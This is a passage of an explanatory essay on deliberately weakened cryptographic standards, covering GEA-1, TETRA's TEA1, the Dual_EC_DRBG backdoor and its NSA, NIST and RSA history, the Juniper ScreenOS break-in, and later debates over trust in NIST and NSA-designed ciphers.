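ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in every phone they tested, including the iPhone 8 and the Samsung Galaxy S9. Hardly any network still used it, but an attacker with a fake base station could switch a phone to GEA-1 and, under some conditions, recover the key of an earlier conversation that had used a better cipher. Much as with FREAK, an unwanted older mode put users of the newer one at risk.

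By 2021, according to the university's announcement, the threat was no longer significant because most traffic had a further layer of encryption, but the paper adds that an attacker could still see which sites a phone contacted. Users in the early 2000s were much more exposed, since most internet traffic then had no other protection. After the disclosure, the industry's certification scheme added tests that new phones do not support GEA-1, and ETSI decided to retire GEA-2 as well.

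### TEA1: an 80-bit key worth 32

TETRA is a radio standard that ETSI developed in the 1990s. According to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023), police forces, armies, railways and power companies use it, and it is used in critical infrastructure in more than 100 countries. Its original version had four secret ciphers, which only manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement could examine. Three Dutch researchers extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), was the first public in-depth security analysis of the standard.

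One of the ciphers, TEA1, has a hidden step that reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. This leaves 4.3 billion possible keys, about 280 trillion times fewer than the customer had reason to expect and 256 times fewer than even a 40-bit export cipher offered. The researchers could find the key in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop.

ETSI first responded by rejecting the word "backdoor". Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* quotes a spokesperson who said that the institute had specified the standards together with national security agencies and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. Schneier replied that this was the very definition of a backdoor, and he is right, whatever the reason for building in the weakness.

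In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, said the cipher's key was 80 bits long, but that with 80 bits of actual strength "it wouldn't be exportable". He said ETSI's cryptographers had designed the cipher with help from "some government authorities", and that even the group in charge of TETRA did not know its strength had been reduced until they received the finished algorithm.

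Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, but his own rule of thumb, that computers double in power every 18 months, suggests otherwise. If one machine now needs a minute to break a 32-bit key, a comparable machine then would have needed about 72 days. A hundred of them would have needed less than a day, so the key would have stopped a hobbyist but probably not an intelligence service.

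Murgatroyd also argued that customers were responsible for checking that their radios were secure enough. The interviewer pointed out that a power company would see only the products it was allowed to buy, and would not hear that other buyers got something better. He conceded the point. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers had known about the reduction and could have advised their customers, but she did not say that they had. The buyers were in much the same position as Crypto AG's customers, although the motive ETSI gives is compliance with export law rather than espionage.

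Another TETRA cipher, TEA3, shows how hard it is to judge such designs from the outside. It contains a badly constructed component, which one cryptographer told the interviewer "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor". Gregor Leander, who had worked on GEA-1, and his team examined the component and agreed that it was poor, but could not find a way to exploit it. British government cryptographers had also told Murgatroyd that it was not a problem, but the interviewer found this unconvincing given the source.

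ETSI produced three replacement ciphers and at first kept these secret too, following what Murgatroyd called a strong recommendation from governments. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that ETSI decided to publish the details of its algorithms only after the Dutch researchers had reverse-engineered them. Secrecy had made the weakness last longer. The export modes in web software were open to inspection, and browser makers could issue corrections within days of hearing about FREAK. For about 25 years, nobody outside the group who had signed agreements could publicly warn TEA1's users. A revised standard also does not fix radios already in service.

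The weakened cipher was also used within Europe. ETSI had reserved TEA2, a stronger cipher, for European police and other public safety services, so critical infrastructure operators could not use it. In announcing a December 2023 talk, also called *All cops are broadcasting*, the Dutch researchers said they would describe how the TEA1 backdoor had spread throughout Europe and the "vast amount" of work still needed to secure critical infrastructure.

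## Dual_EC_DRBG: a random number standard with a suspected backdoor

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a pseudo-random number generator that NIST approved in 2006 as one of four in the standard SP 800-90. It has a weakness that is useful only to someone who holds a particular secret number. That person can take a short stretch of the generator's output and calculate what it will produce next, including secret keys. By contrast, anyone with a fast enough computer could break an export-grade key, and anyone who learned TEA1's design could break TEA1. Cryptographers agree that the secret number exists, but outsiders cannot establish whether the NSA, which supplied the generator, has ever had it.

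### One state and two points

A generator of this kind keeps an internal state, a number that changes at every step. The software uses the current state to calculate both the next state and the output. Both calculations have to be hard to reverse, because anyone who learns the state can run the generator forward and predict its later output.

Dual EC does both calculations on an elliptic curve, a set of points whose coordinates x and y satisfy a certain equation. A rule for adding points lets software add s copies of a point P to get another point on the curve, written sP. This is quick even if s has nearly 80 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from P and sP. This is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, and ordinary digital signatures also rely on its difficulty.

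The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If the state is s, then, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the basic version:

- the next state is the x-coordinate of sP
- the output is the x-coordinate of sQ, without its first 16 bits

On the smallest of the standard's curves, each step gives 30 bytes of output.

The weakness lies in the relation between the two points. The curve has a prime number of points, so there is always a whole number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d and sees the point sQ can multiply it by d:

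d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so this person can now predict the outputs that follow.

The same effect occurs with ordinary powers if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so P is 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows d can calculate 17³, which also leaves 14, and then predict the next output, 5¹⁴, which leaves 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trial and error. On the real curve, the best known methods for finding d take about as long as searching for a 128-bit key.

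The 16 missing bits are only a small obstacle because they have 65,536 possible values. About half of these match no point on the curve, and checking the rest against the next output identifies the right one.

An eavesdropper often sees some of the generator's output, because encryption protocols send certain random numbers unencrypted. For example, a web server sends a new random value at the start of each connection and may then use the same generator to create the secret key.

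Examining P and Q does not reveal whether anyone knows d. A designer can choose Q by a method that leaves d unknown to everyone, or choose a secret number first and calculate Q from it, and Q looks the same either way. Crypto AG's customers had some chance of finding the flaw in their machines by analysis. With Dual EC, analysts found the flaw before NIST approved the standard, but they still could not tell whether anyone could exploit it.

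### Through ANSI and ISO to NIST

Academic cryptographers examine many of the proposals that NIST receives, but they had little influence at the two bodies where Dual EC went first. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) charges membership fees that few universities pay, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits only national standards bodies. Kostyuk and Landau call starting there a clever move by the NSA because it kept the generator away from early public scrutiny.

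In 2003 ISO was far along in developing its own standard for random number generators, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. The United States was the only country to object to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's unfinished work. The replacement contained Dual EC, with the same points P and Q that NIST later adopted. The standard ISO published in 2005 included Dual EC.

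NIST also built on ANSI's work. At a NIST workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. Several NSA employees took part in the workshop but did not present the generator, and the workshop documents did not name a designer. Johnson conceded that the generator was slow but claimed that it gave "increased assurance" because its security was tied to a well-known hard problem.

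NIST was poorly placed to check this. John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees listed as authors of SP 800-90, noted in a draft section on generators of this type that he had reached the limit of his expertise, and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could look it over. He later said publicly that the NSA had provided Dual EC. NIST therefore relied on the NSA, which had designed the generator, to judge whether it was sound.

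On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". If that was right, someone had picked a secret number and calculated Q from it, and anyone who knew that number could easily calculate d. Johnson added that Q could also be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

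This exchange became public in 2014 and is probably the most damaging document about the design. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for the NSA's instruction. But Johnson did not work for the NSA, and he may have been repeating what he had been told about Q or stating his own assumption.

Kelsey reports that Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, told the ANSI group about the possible backdoor in 2005. The NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with these points to pass government certification, and that other users could reasonably be allowed to generate their own. Kostyuk and Landau report that NIST investigated whether someone had corrupted the algorithm and found no evidence of it. They argue that NIST should have asked whether someone could have done so.

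NIST's solution was to add an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, though it advised against doing so in case they ended up with weak ones. In another paragraph, NIST required the standard's own points in any product seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the security rules for encryption products sold to the US government. The certification tests covered only those points.

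A company that followed the appendix would therefore have lost its certificate, and certification was the best reason to include such a slow generator. The conflict may have been an oversight, since the certification rule was already in ANSI's June 2004 draft and nobody changed it when the new option was added. But NIST could have avoided the problem by generating a new Q openly, keeping the NSA's Q as an option for the agency's devices, and recommending the new one to everyone else.

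NIST published its draft on 16 December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and issued the standard in June 2006. In March 2007 it made a small change that helped anyone who knew d. The 2006 version let users mix extra input, such as the time, into the state, which often prevented someone who knew d from computing the next state from an output. The 2007 version added one more update of the state, which made that computation possible again. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that without helping an attacker.

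Tanja Lange noticed the change only in January 2014, according to Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a page on Bernstein and colleagues' website about the affair. The change seems to have limited practical importance, because none of the attacks that researchers tested that year depended on it.

### Warnings before and after approval

By January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that worked on elliptic curve encryption, had filed a provisional patent application that described the backdoor. It explained that the people who set the standard might hold information that let them determine all of the generator's future output. The application covered ways to prevent this and ways to use it for key escrow, the idea behind the Clipper chip.

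The US patent office sends applications that may affect national security to defence agencies, which can ask it to keep them secret. It referred Certicom's application to the Defense Department in spring 2005, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the backdoor by April 2005. In February 2006 the department recommended against secrecy. This is slightly odd if the government wanted to protect a backdoor, though the reviewers may not have known of one. The NSA made the same recommendation about a later filing in April 2007, but secrecy would have achieved little because the World Intellectual Property Organization had already published the application in July 2006.

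Certicom never drew attention to the filings, which went generally unnoticed until December 2013. Brown wrote in 2014 that he had tried to make the possibility of a backdoor public, "at first quietly", and had expected NIST and the ANSI group to withdraw the default points once others raised the alarm.

Researchers also warned about the quality of the random numbers. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was more biased than its proponents had acknowledged. He thought the flaw had a modest practical effect but was still unacceptable. Two months later, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of the Technische Universiteit Eindhoven improved his attack, called the generator insecure, and saw no reason to use it.

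The obvious remedy for the bias was to output far fewer bits at each step. This would also have closed the backdoor, since an eavesdropper would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST did not reduce the number of bits. Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the 1 February deadline, but NIST considered other people's comments that arrived on 3 February and 31 March, so lateness hardly explains its decision.

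Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow gave the warning that cryptographers remember in August 2007, in a short talk at the annual Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. Their slide deck, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, points out that the standard did not state how Q had been derived, and shows that someone who knew a number relating the two points could recover the generator's state. They stated on one slide that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately inserting a backdoor. They suggested using different points and outputting fewer bits.

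That November, Bruce Schneier told readers of Wired not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the generator. Critics had no way to meet this standard of proof, because someone who used d to eavesdrop would leave no evidence for NIST to find.

### Why a slow and suspect generator survived

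Dual EC had no technical advantage that might explain its survival. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) estimates that it was about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the standard, even with every known optimisation. By the end of 2007 cryptographers regarded it as dead. It still remained in hundreds of certified products, according to Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS*.

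In most of these, Dual EC was probably only an option. The certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, included it, but a bug made the library fail its self-test whenever someone switched the generator on. Bernstein and colleagues reasonably guess that nobody ever used the generator in that library.

The important exception was BSAFE, a toolkit from the American company RSA Security that other companies built into their products. BSAFE used Dual EC unless a developer chose another generator. The Reuters report *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) cites two sources familiar with the contract who said RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. This was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year.

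RSA had been a leading opponent of the Clipper chip, so customers had reason to trust it on this subject. Most of the dozen current and former employees whom Menn interviewed thought the company was wrong to accept such a contract. Several also said government officials misled RSA by presenting the generator as a secure technical advance. A longer version of the report, *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer*, adds that business managers rather than technical staff handled the deal, and that former employees recalled no alarm at the time.

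The longer version also describes how the contract may have helped Dual EC win NIST approval. RSA adopted the generator before NIST approved it, and the NSA then cited its early use inside the government as an argument for approval. This account comes from a single unnamed official, but the order of events is consistent with the dates RSA itself gave.

Within days, RSA "categorically" denied having a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into BSAFE, in a statement quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*. RSA said it had made Dual EC the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in a joint effort to strengthen encryption. It also said it had never kept its relationship with the agency secret, according to CDRinfo's *RSA Denies Claims Regarding "Secret Contract" With NSA* (2013). GeekWire also quotes RSA as saying that it never discloses details of customer engagements and has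 never entered a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products".

RSA was denying that it had knowingly sold a bad product. It could have taken the money for a generator it believed to be sound, and Menn's more sympathetic sources describe the deal that way. But even if so, that does not explain why RSA kept the generator as its default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the company's encryption tools by then sold mainly to the US government and its suppliers, and that the default helped meet certification requirements. That is a plausible commercial motive, though the other three generators in the standard would presumably have met those requirements too.

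Suppliers seem to have wanted Dual_EC_DRBG. Schneier told a Canadian newspaper in *The strange connection between the NSA* (2014) that government contractors were demanding it "while we were saying don't use it". RSA did not advise developers to stop using its default generator until September 2013, according to an update to Matthew Green's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

### What the Bullrun documents prove

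RSA's advice followed disclosures on 5 September 2013, when the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents concerned Bullrun, the NSA's secret programme for defeating encryption, and included the SIGINT Enabling budget request. The aims listed in the request included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

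These passages prove a policy of weakening products, but they do not mention Dual EC. The New York Times made the link, reporting that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness "discovered by two Microsoft cryptographers in 2007". According to the newspaper, the NSA wrote the standard, pushed it on the international group, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". The first article did not name the standard, but its description fits no other, and the newspaper identified it as Dual EC five days later.

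The public knows these memos only through the newspaper's report. The newspaper hedged with the word "appear" and got at least one detail wrong, placing ISO's adoption after NIST's when ISO had published first. It also isn't clear whether the memos describe a backdoor or only a successful campaign to get a standard adopted, since an agency could boast of finesse in either case.

Later accounts often go further. The newspaper article that quotes Schneier on contractors states that the leaked documents revealed that the NSA held the secret keys, but no published document shows this. In a single article, Kostyuk and Landau write both that the NSA built a backdoor and, more cautiously, that there was "strong reason to believe" it knew the relation between the points. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, October 2026) mentions in passing, as fact, that the NSA had inserted a backdoor.

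### How useful the backdoor would have been

In the 2014 study of practical attacks, the researchers did not know d, so they took four software libraries that offered Dual EC and replaced P and Q in each with a pair whose relation they did know. They then tried to decrypt web connections protected by TLS. The experiment shows what an agency with d could have done, but not that any agency had it.

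They succeeded with all four, although OpenSSL worked only after they had repaired its bug. On a small cluster of 16 processors, the worst-case times were:

| Library | Dual EC on by default? | Time to decrypt a connection |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | 2.4 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 1 to 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, repaired | No | 1 second to 83 minutes, or much longer |

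The differences in attack time came from details outside the generator itself. BSAFE for C exposed a longer unbroken stretch of random bytes at the start of a connection than the Java version did, so an attacker had far fewer possibilities to check. OpenSSL mixed extra input into the state, so the time depended on how much of that input an attacker could guess. About a thousand processors would have cut most of the attacks to under a minute.

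Checkoway and colleagues concluded that a motivated attacker who knew d could decrypt chosen targets in every case, and could probably monitor all connections made with BSAFE for C. The attack also worked on recorded traffic, so an agency could store messages and read them later. With some signature types, it also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server.

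How many people were exposed is hard to know. The researchers collected responses from 21.8 million web servers, but they could not count those using BSAFE for C, the easiest library to attack, because it normally leaves no recognisable trace in a connection. SChannel does leave a trace, but Dual EC was off by default there.

They found code in BSAFE for an unofficial TLS extension called Extended Random. Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, and Margaret Salter of the NSA had proposed it in 2008 at the US Defense Department's request. The extension made computers send longer random values unencrypted, which would have made an attack on Dual EC up to 65,000 times faster. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a term the proposal did not define and that Bernstein and colleagues say cryptographers rarely use.

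Extended Random never became a standard, and the code was switched off in the version of BSAFE for Java that the researchers studied. A 2012 survey of TLS traffic found requests for it in only about one connection in 77,000. Without knowledge of d, the extension would have been pointless but harmless. It looks more suspicious alongside Dual EC, though the study did not try to determine whether anyone planned the combination.

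In May 2014, the month after the researchers posted their results, Richard George, a former technical director in the NSA's defensive branch, told a conference that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and demonstrate the attack in real life. "No one has done it yet", he said.

### The evidence about intent

In his talk, George also gave the fullest innocent explanation from someone who had worked at the NSA. He said the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard so that the agency itself could use the generator. He had thought that nobody else would choose it, because it was ugly and slow, and that anyone who did could use different points.

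This would explain why the NSA asked for certification of its existing devices, but it fits poorly with the rule that denied certification to other points, and even less well with the reported payment to make Dual EC the default in a commercial product. The NSA's own use of Dual EC would not rule out a backdoor either. If only the NSA knew d, its devices would have been safe from everyone else, which is the reasoning behind NOBUS.

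A related suspicion about the NSA turned out to be unfounded. The agency had also supplied the random-looking "seeds" from which NIST derived its standard elliptic curves, including the one used in the basic version of Dual EC. For more than 25 years nobody could explain where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to produce curves only it could break. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) showed that the NSA's programmers had generated the seeds with a standard random number function, started with the current time.

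Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the result by reimplementing the procedure. He calculated that even if the NSA could have picked any moment in 1997 or 1998, it would have had only about a billion seeds to choose from, too few to deliberately find a curve in a rare weak class. The NSA's Jerry Solinas had wrongly remembered making the seeds from a joke sentence.

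So an unexplained number from the NSA is not proof of a backdoor, even when the agency's account of it is mistaken. But the discovery does not remove the suspicion about Dual EC. Schneier (2023) had already pointed out in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the seeds differ from Dual EC's constants. The suspicion about the curves also required a class of weak curves that no outside researcher had ever found, whereas the way to exploit Dual EC has been public since 2006. NIST also published the curves' seeds, which gave researchers something to trace, but it published Q without any seed.

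The NSA very likely knew d. Johnson's email suggests that someone calculated Q from a secret number, the NSA blocked the safer method, and the budget documents show that weakening standards was agency policy. The contract with RSA, if Menn's sources are right, is hard to explain if the NSA wanted the generator only for its own devices. But each of these points depends on someone's description or on an inference about motives. If d ever became public, anyone could verify it in a fraction of a second by checking whether d times Q equals P.

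## After Dual_EC_DRBG: the Juniper break-in and the changes at NIST

On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in its NetScreen firewalls. The code could let an attacker decrypt virtual private network (VPN) connections, which organisations use to link their offices and staff over the internet. NetScreen's customers included major banks, the US Defense Department and nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021).

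Outside researchers soon found that the intruders had replaced the point Q in the Dual EC generator that NetScreen used. Anyone who knows the secret number d that corresponds to Q can predict the generator's output, and whoever chose the new Q could also have chosen its d.

### A safeguard that never ran

In October 2008, a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, Juniper added Dual EC to version 6.2 of ScreenOS, its firewalls' operating system. The company took two precautions that seemed sensible. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and it fed Dual EC's output into an older generator, X9.31, so that outsiders would never see the raw numbers an attack requires.

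Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, examined dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. It was supposed to keep producing bytes until a counter reached 32, but the routine that fetched its seed from Dual EC used the same counter and had already set it to 32. That routine also left Dual EC's output in the memory where the rest of the software looked for finished random numbers. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this code but missed it until one of them, Willem Pinckaers, found it.

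Other changes in the same release made an attack easier. When two computers set up a VPN connection, each sends the other a random value called a nonce, normally unencrypted. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes of a single Dual EC output. ScreenOS 6.1 had sent 20-byte nonces, as most such devices do, but version 6.2 sent 32-byte nonces, and the first 30 bytes came from one output. Version 6.2 also prepared nonces in advance and usually generated a connection's nonce before its secret key. Since an attacker can run Dual EC forward but not backward, this order often let them decrypt a connection after recording only that one.

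The researchers tested this on a NetScreen device they had bought. They installed a Q whose d they knew, set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted all three from the recorded traffic. With some older settings, an attacker would also have had to guess a password.

As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. Some have an innocent explanation, since preparing nonces in advance makes connections faster. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes, but no one can tell from the software alone why Juniper lengthened them.

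### One changed value

The intruders' Q first appeared in versions of ScreenOS that Juniper released in August and September 2012. Their only other change to the generator was apparently to the expected answer in a self-test. A second unauthorised change, in place by April 2013, added a master password for the firewalls.

Customers could not have detected the new Q by testing the output, because it looked just as random as before. In the Debian case, by contrast, researchers could find the flaw by observing the keys that computers used. Government certification did not help either, because the accredited laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS with X9.31 as its random number generator did not notice that X9.31 never ran.

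After the September 2013 reports about the NSA, Juniper reassured customers that ScreenOS used the company's own points and passed Dual EC's output through X9.31. Neither was true by then. When Juniper discovered the tampering in 2015, it first restored its old Q. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

The case shows that an outsider can take over a NOBUS backdoor without breaking its mathematics. The intruders replaced the public constant in Juniper's code with one whose d they knew, so they did not need to steal or calculate Juniper's d, if anyone had it. Critics of built-in access had mostly warned about theft of the secret key. When a firewall was updated, any agency that had been using the old d would have lost access to it, while the intruders gained access to a product that the US government itself used.

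An intruder who can rewrite a company's source code can sabotage any product, as a defender of NOBUS could answer. But Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding such access to a program that lacks it usually takes many invasive changes, any of which might attract attention. In Juniper's code, most of those changes had already been made. An agency estimating how long its exclusive access will last therefore has to consider how well the manufacturer protects its source code, as well as how hard it is to find d.

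### What remains unexplained

Juniper has never publicly named the intruders. Schneier (2020), in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, quotes a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the case said investigators had blamed the Chinese government. The two would not describe the evidence. A year later, Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

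In Bloomberg's account, the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012, then returned and altered it on a server where Juniper prepared new versions. Juniper noticed the theft but mistook it for commercial espionage, and played it down when it informed the FBI and the Defense Department. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. The account is detailed and plausible, but the document is not public. One date also looks wrong, because Bloomberg says the hackers added the second backdoor, the master password, in 2014, but it was already in the April 2013 version.

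Bloomberg also reported that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Defense Department made it a condition for certain future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew some experts suspected a backdoor. It attributed this to a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees. The department declined to discuss it. The account resembles the one about RSA, which also adopted the generator for a large customer's money despite doubts about it.

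But it does not explain Juniper's Q. If the purpose was to let the NSA read NetScreen traffic, using Juniper's own Q would have prevented that, unless the agency supplied that Q or somehow learned the matching d. Juniper has not disclosed how it generated Q. Matthew Green noted on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) that the company could have derived Q in a way that outsiders could check, but offered no evidence that it had.

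cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020) recounts that in June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden's office sent Juniper questions about the investigation the company had announced more than four years earlier. Juniper replied in July, blaming a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and adding little else. The NSA had told Wyden's staff in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the document.

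Menn (2020), in *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products*, reported that the agency was equally unhelpful about its current policy. Three former intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA had adopted new rules after the Snowden leaks to make its special access less likely to be exposed or compromised. Wyden's aides could not obtain even the gist of these rules. The NSA official Anne Neuberger said, "We don't share specific processes and procedures." Schneier agreed that the specifics could stay secret but argued that a democracy's citizens should know the general policy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020) noted that the government had already released the outlines of a related policy on when agencies disclose the software flaws they find.

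Nobody has shown that the intruders decrypted anyone's traffic. No victim other than Juniper has come forward, and the company told customers they had no way to check. Kostyuk and Landau write that an adversarial state "hacked and used" the backdoored algorithm, which is a reasonable suspicion but goes beyond the public evidence.

### NIST changes its rules

NIST dropped Dual EC two years before anyone outside Juniper knew about the break-in. It advised strongly against using the generator and reopened the standard for comment within days of the September 2013 newspaper reports. It published a draft without Dual EC on 21 April 2014 and the final revision in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Cryptographers had understood the mathematical weakness since at least 2007, so the new information in the newspaper reports was about the algorithm's supplier. NIST later told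 Bloomberg that it "no longer had full trust in the base assumptions" behind the algorithm's security.

NIST could not stop dealing with the NSA, because federal law requires it to consult the agency. For years it had also been the weaker partner. Under a 1989 agreement, each agency had three people on a joint working group, but disputes could go up to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and Defense was likely to prevail. A new agreement in 2010 improved NIST's position. Kostyuk and Landau think NIST's main mistake with Dual EC was failing to anticipate that the NSA might act as an adversary.

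In spring 2014 a panel of outside experts reviewed NIST's cryptographic work. They said the institute needed to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, wanted all communication between the two agencies about standards to be in writing and on the public record. Civil society groups had asked NIST to explain publicly what the NSA contributed to each future standard and which changes it requested. One of them, the Center for Democracy and Technology, also asked whether NIST trained its staff to recognise attempts at subversion.

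Under rules revised in 2016, NIST accepts contributions to proposed standards only in writing. If the NSA or another agency helps design a standard, NIST names that agency, though not necessarily the employees involved. Under these rules, NIST would have had to name the NSA as the source of Dual EC.

Records show who proposed a constant but not whether the proposer knows a secret about it, so NIST needs people who can recognise a suspicious design. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC and more than three times as many by 2019. It also hosts five or six visiting researchers a year, some paid by foreign governments.

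### How much trust NIST lost

Kostyuk and Landau argue that NIST largely regained the trust of cryptographers. Their best evidence is the response to its search for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST announced the search in 2015 and received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who had served on the review panel, told Kostyuk and Landau that NIST was "doing a good job" in a difficult situation. Daniel Bernstein, whom they consider largely an outlier, thought NIST issued standards too quickly for proper scrutiny and suspected that it still had a private channel to the NSA.

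Taking part in NIST's work is an imperfect measure of trust, though. One eminent cryptographer told them that if NIST chose his algorithm, it would be "used all over the world", which is a good reason to submit one even if you have doubts about NIST. Landau had also served on a federal board that advises NIST, and several of their interviewees had worked closely with the agency. Their evidence shows that NIST kept the cooperation of the experts it needed, but it is a weaker guide to what foreign governments and companies thought.

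Many of those governments and companies had no good alternative. The European Union has excellent cryptographers, but its treaties leave national security to member states, and European policymakers tend to treat cryptography as part of it. European experts told Kostyuk and Landau that Germany, France and Britain had opposed a joint effort on standards, which kept the EU's cybersecurity agency from getting the staff and money it needed. Japan has recommended ciphers since 2000, but few people outside Japan use them. China and Russia also have the expertise, but other countries distrust standards from states that conduct so much surveillance.

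NIST also has a commercial advantage that would be hard to reproduce. US federal agencies often have to use its standards, so manufacturers build them into their products and sell the same products elsewhere. A foreign buyer may therefore use a NIST standard without having any opinion of NIST.

### Simon and Speck

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers a better test of trust in the NSA because its delegates could reject a proposal without giving up anything they already used. In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. The following year the United States proposed them as an ISO standard.

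Delegates from several countries objected, and many of them brought up Dual EC. Menn (2017) reports in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that leaked documents described how the NSA had guided that generator through four ISO meetings. "I don't trust the designers," said the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman. Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". This is much harsher than Kostyuk and Landau's interviews suggest, but it concerns the US officials at ISO, several of whom came from the NSA, rather than NIST.

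Some objections were technical. Designers of a new cipher normally explain their choices and describe the attacks they tried, but the NSA did neither when it published Simon and Speck. Delegates particularly wanted to know how it had chosen the number of rounds, the number of times each cipher repeats its scrambling step. More rounds make a cipher slower but leave a larger safety margin. The NSA provided a 22-page explanation in 2017 and claimed margins averaging about 30 percent. Some delegates combined the figures in that document and calculated much smaller ones. The agency replied that they had misread a cautious estimate.

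In early 2017, 15 countries voted for the ciphers and 8 against, one vote short of the required two thirds. The NSA then withdrew the smaller versions, which were the most likely to be vulnerable, and the next ballot went 15 to 7 in favour. But support fell to 14 votes to 8 in the following round, and the working group cancelled the project in April 2018.

The cancellation did not show that the ciphers were bad. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, Schneier (2018) doubted that they contained backdoors. The NSA stated in a paper for the ISO group that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them. Unlike Dual EC, they had no known place for a designer to hide a secret number. The delegates put the burden of proof on the designer, whereas NIST had put it on Dual EC's critics in 2007. The NSA had to justify its design choices, and its reasons did not convince enough countries.

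This standard of proof may rule out some good ciphers, and ISO did not apply it everywhere. According to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published standards in November 2018 for using Simon and Speck in the radio tags that companies and armed forces use to track goods.

### Open competitions and checkable constants

NIST already knew a better way to choose an algorithm when it approved Dual EC. In 1997 it had begun a public competition for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It asked for comments on the selection criteria, then invited proposals from anywhere in the world. It received 15, only one of them entirely American. Cryptographers presented the candidates at a conference and spent the following years trying to break them. They found flaws in Deutsche Telekom's entry almost immediately. NIST published its reasons for each round of eliminations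 and in 2001 adopted a cipher by two Belgians.

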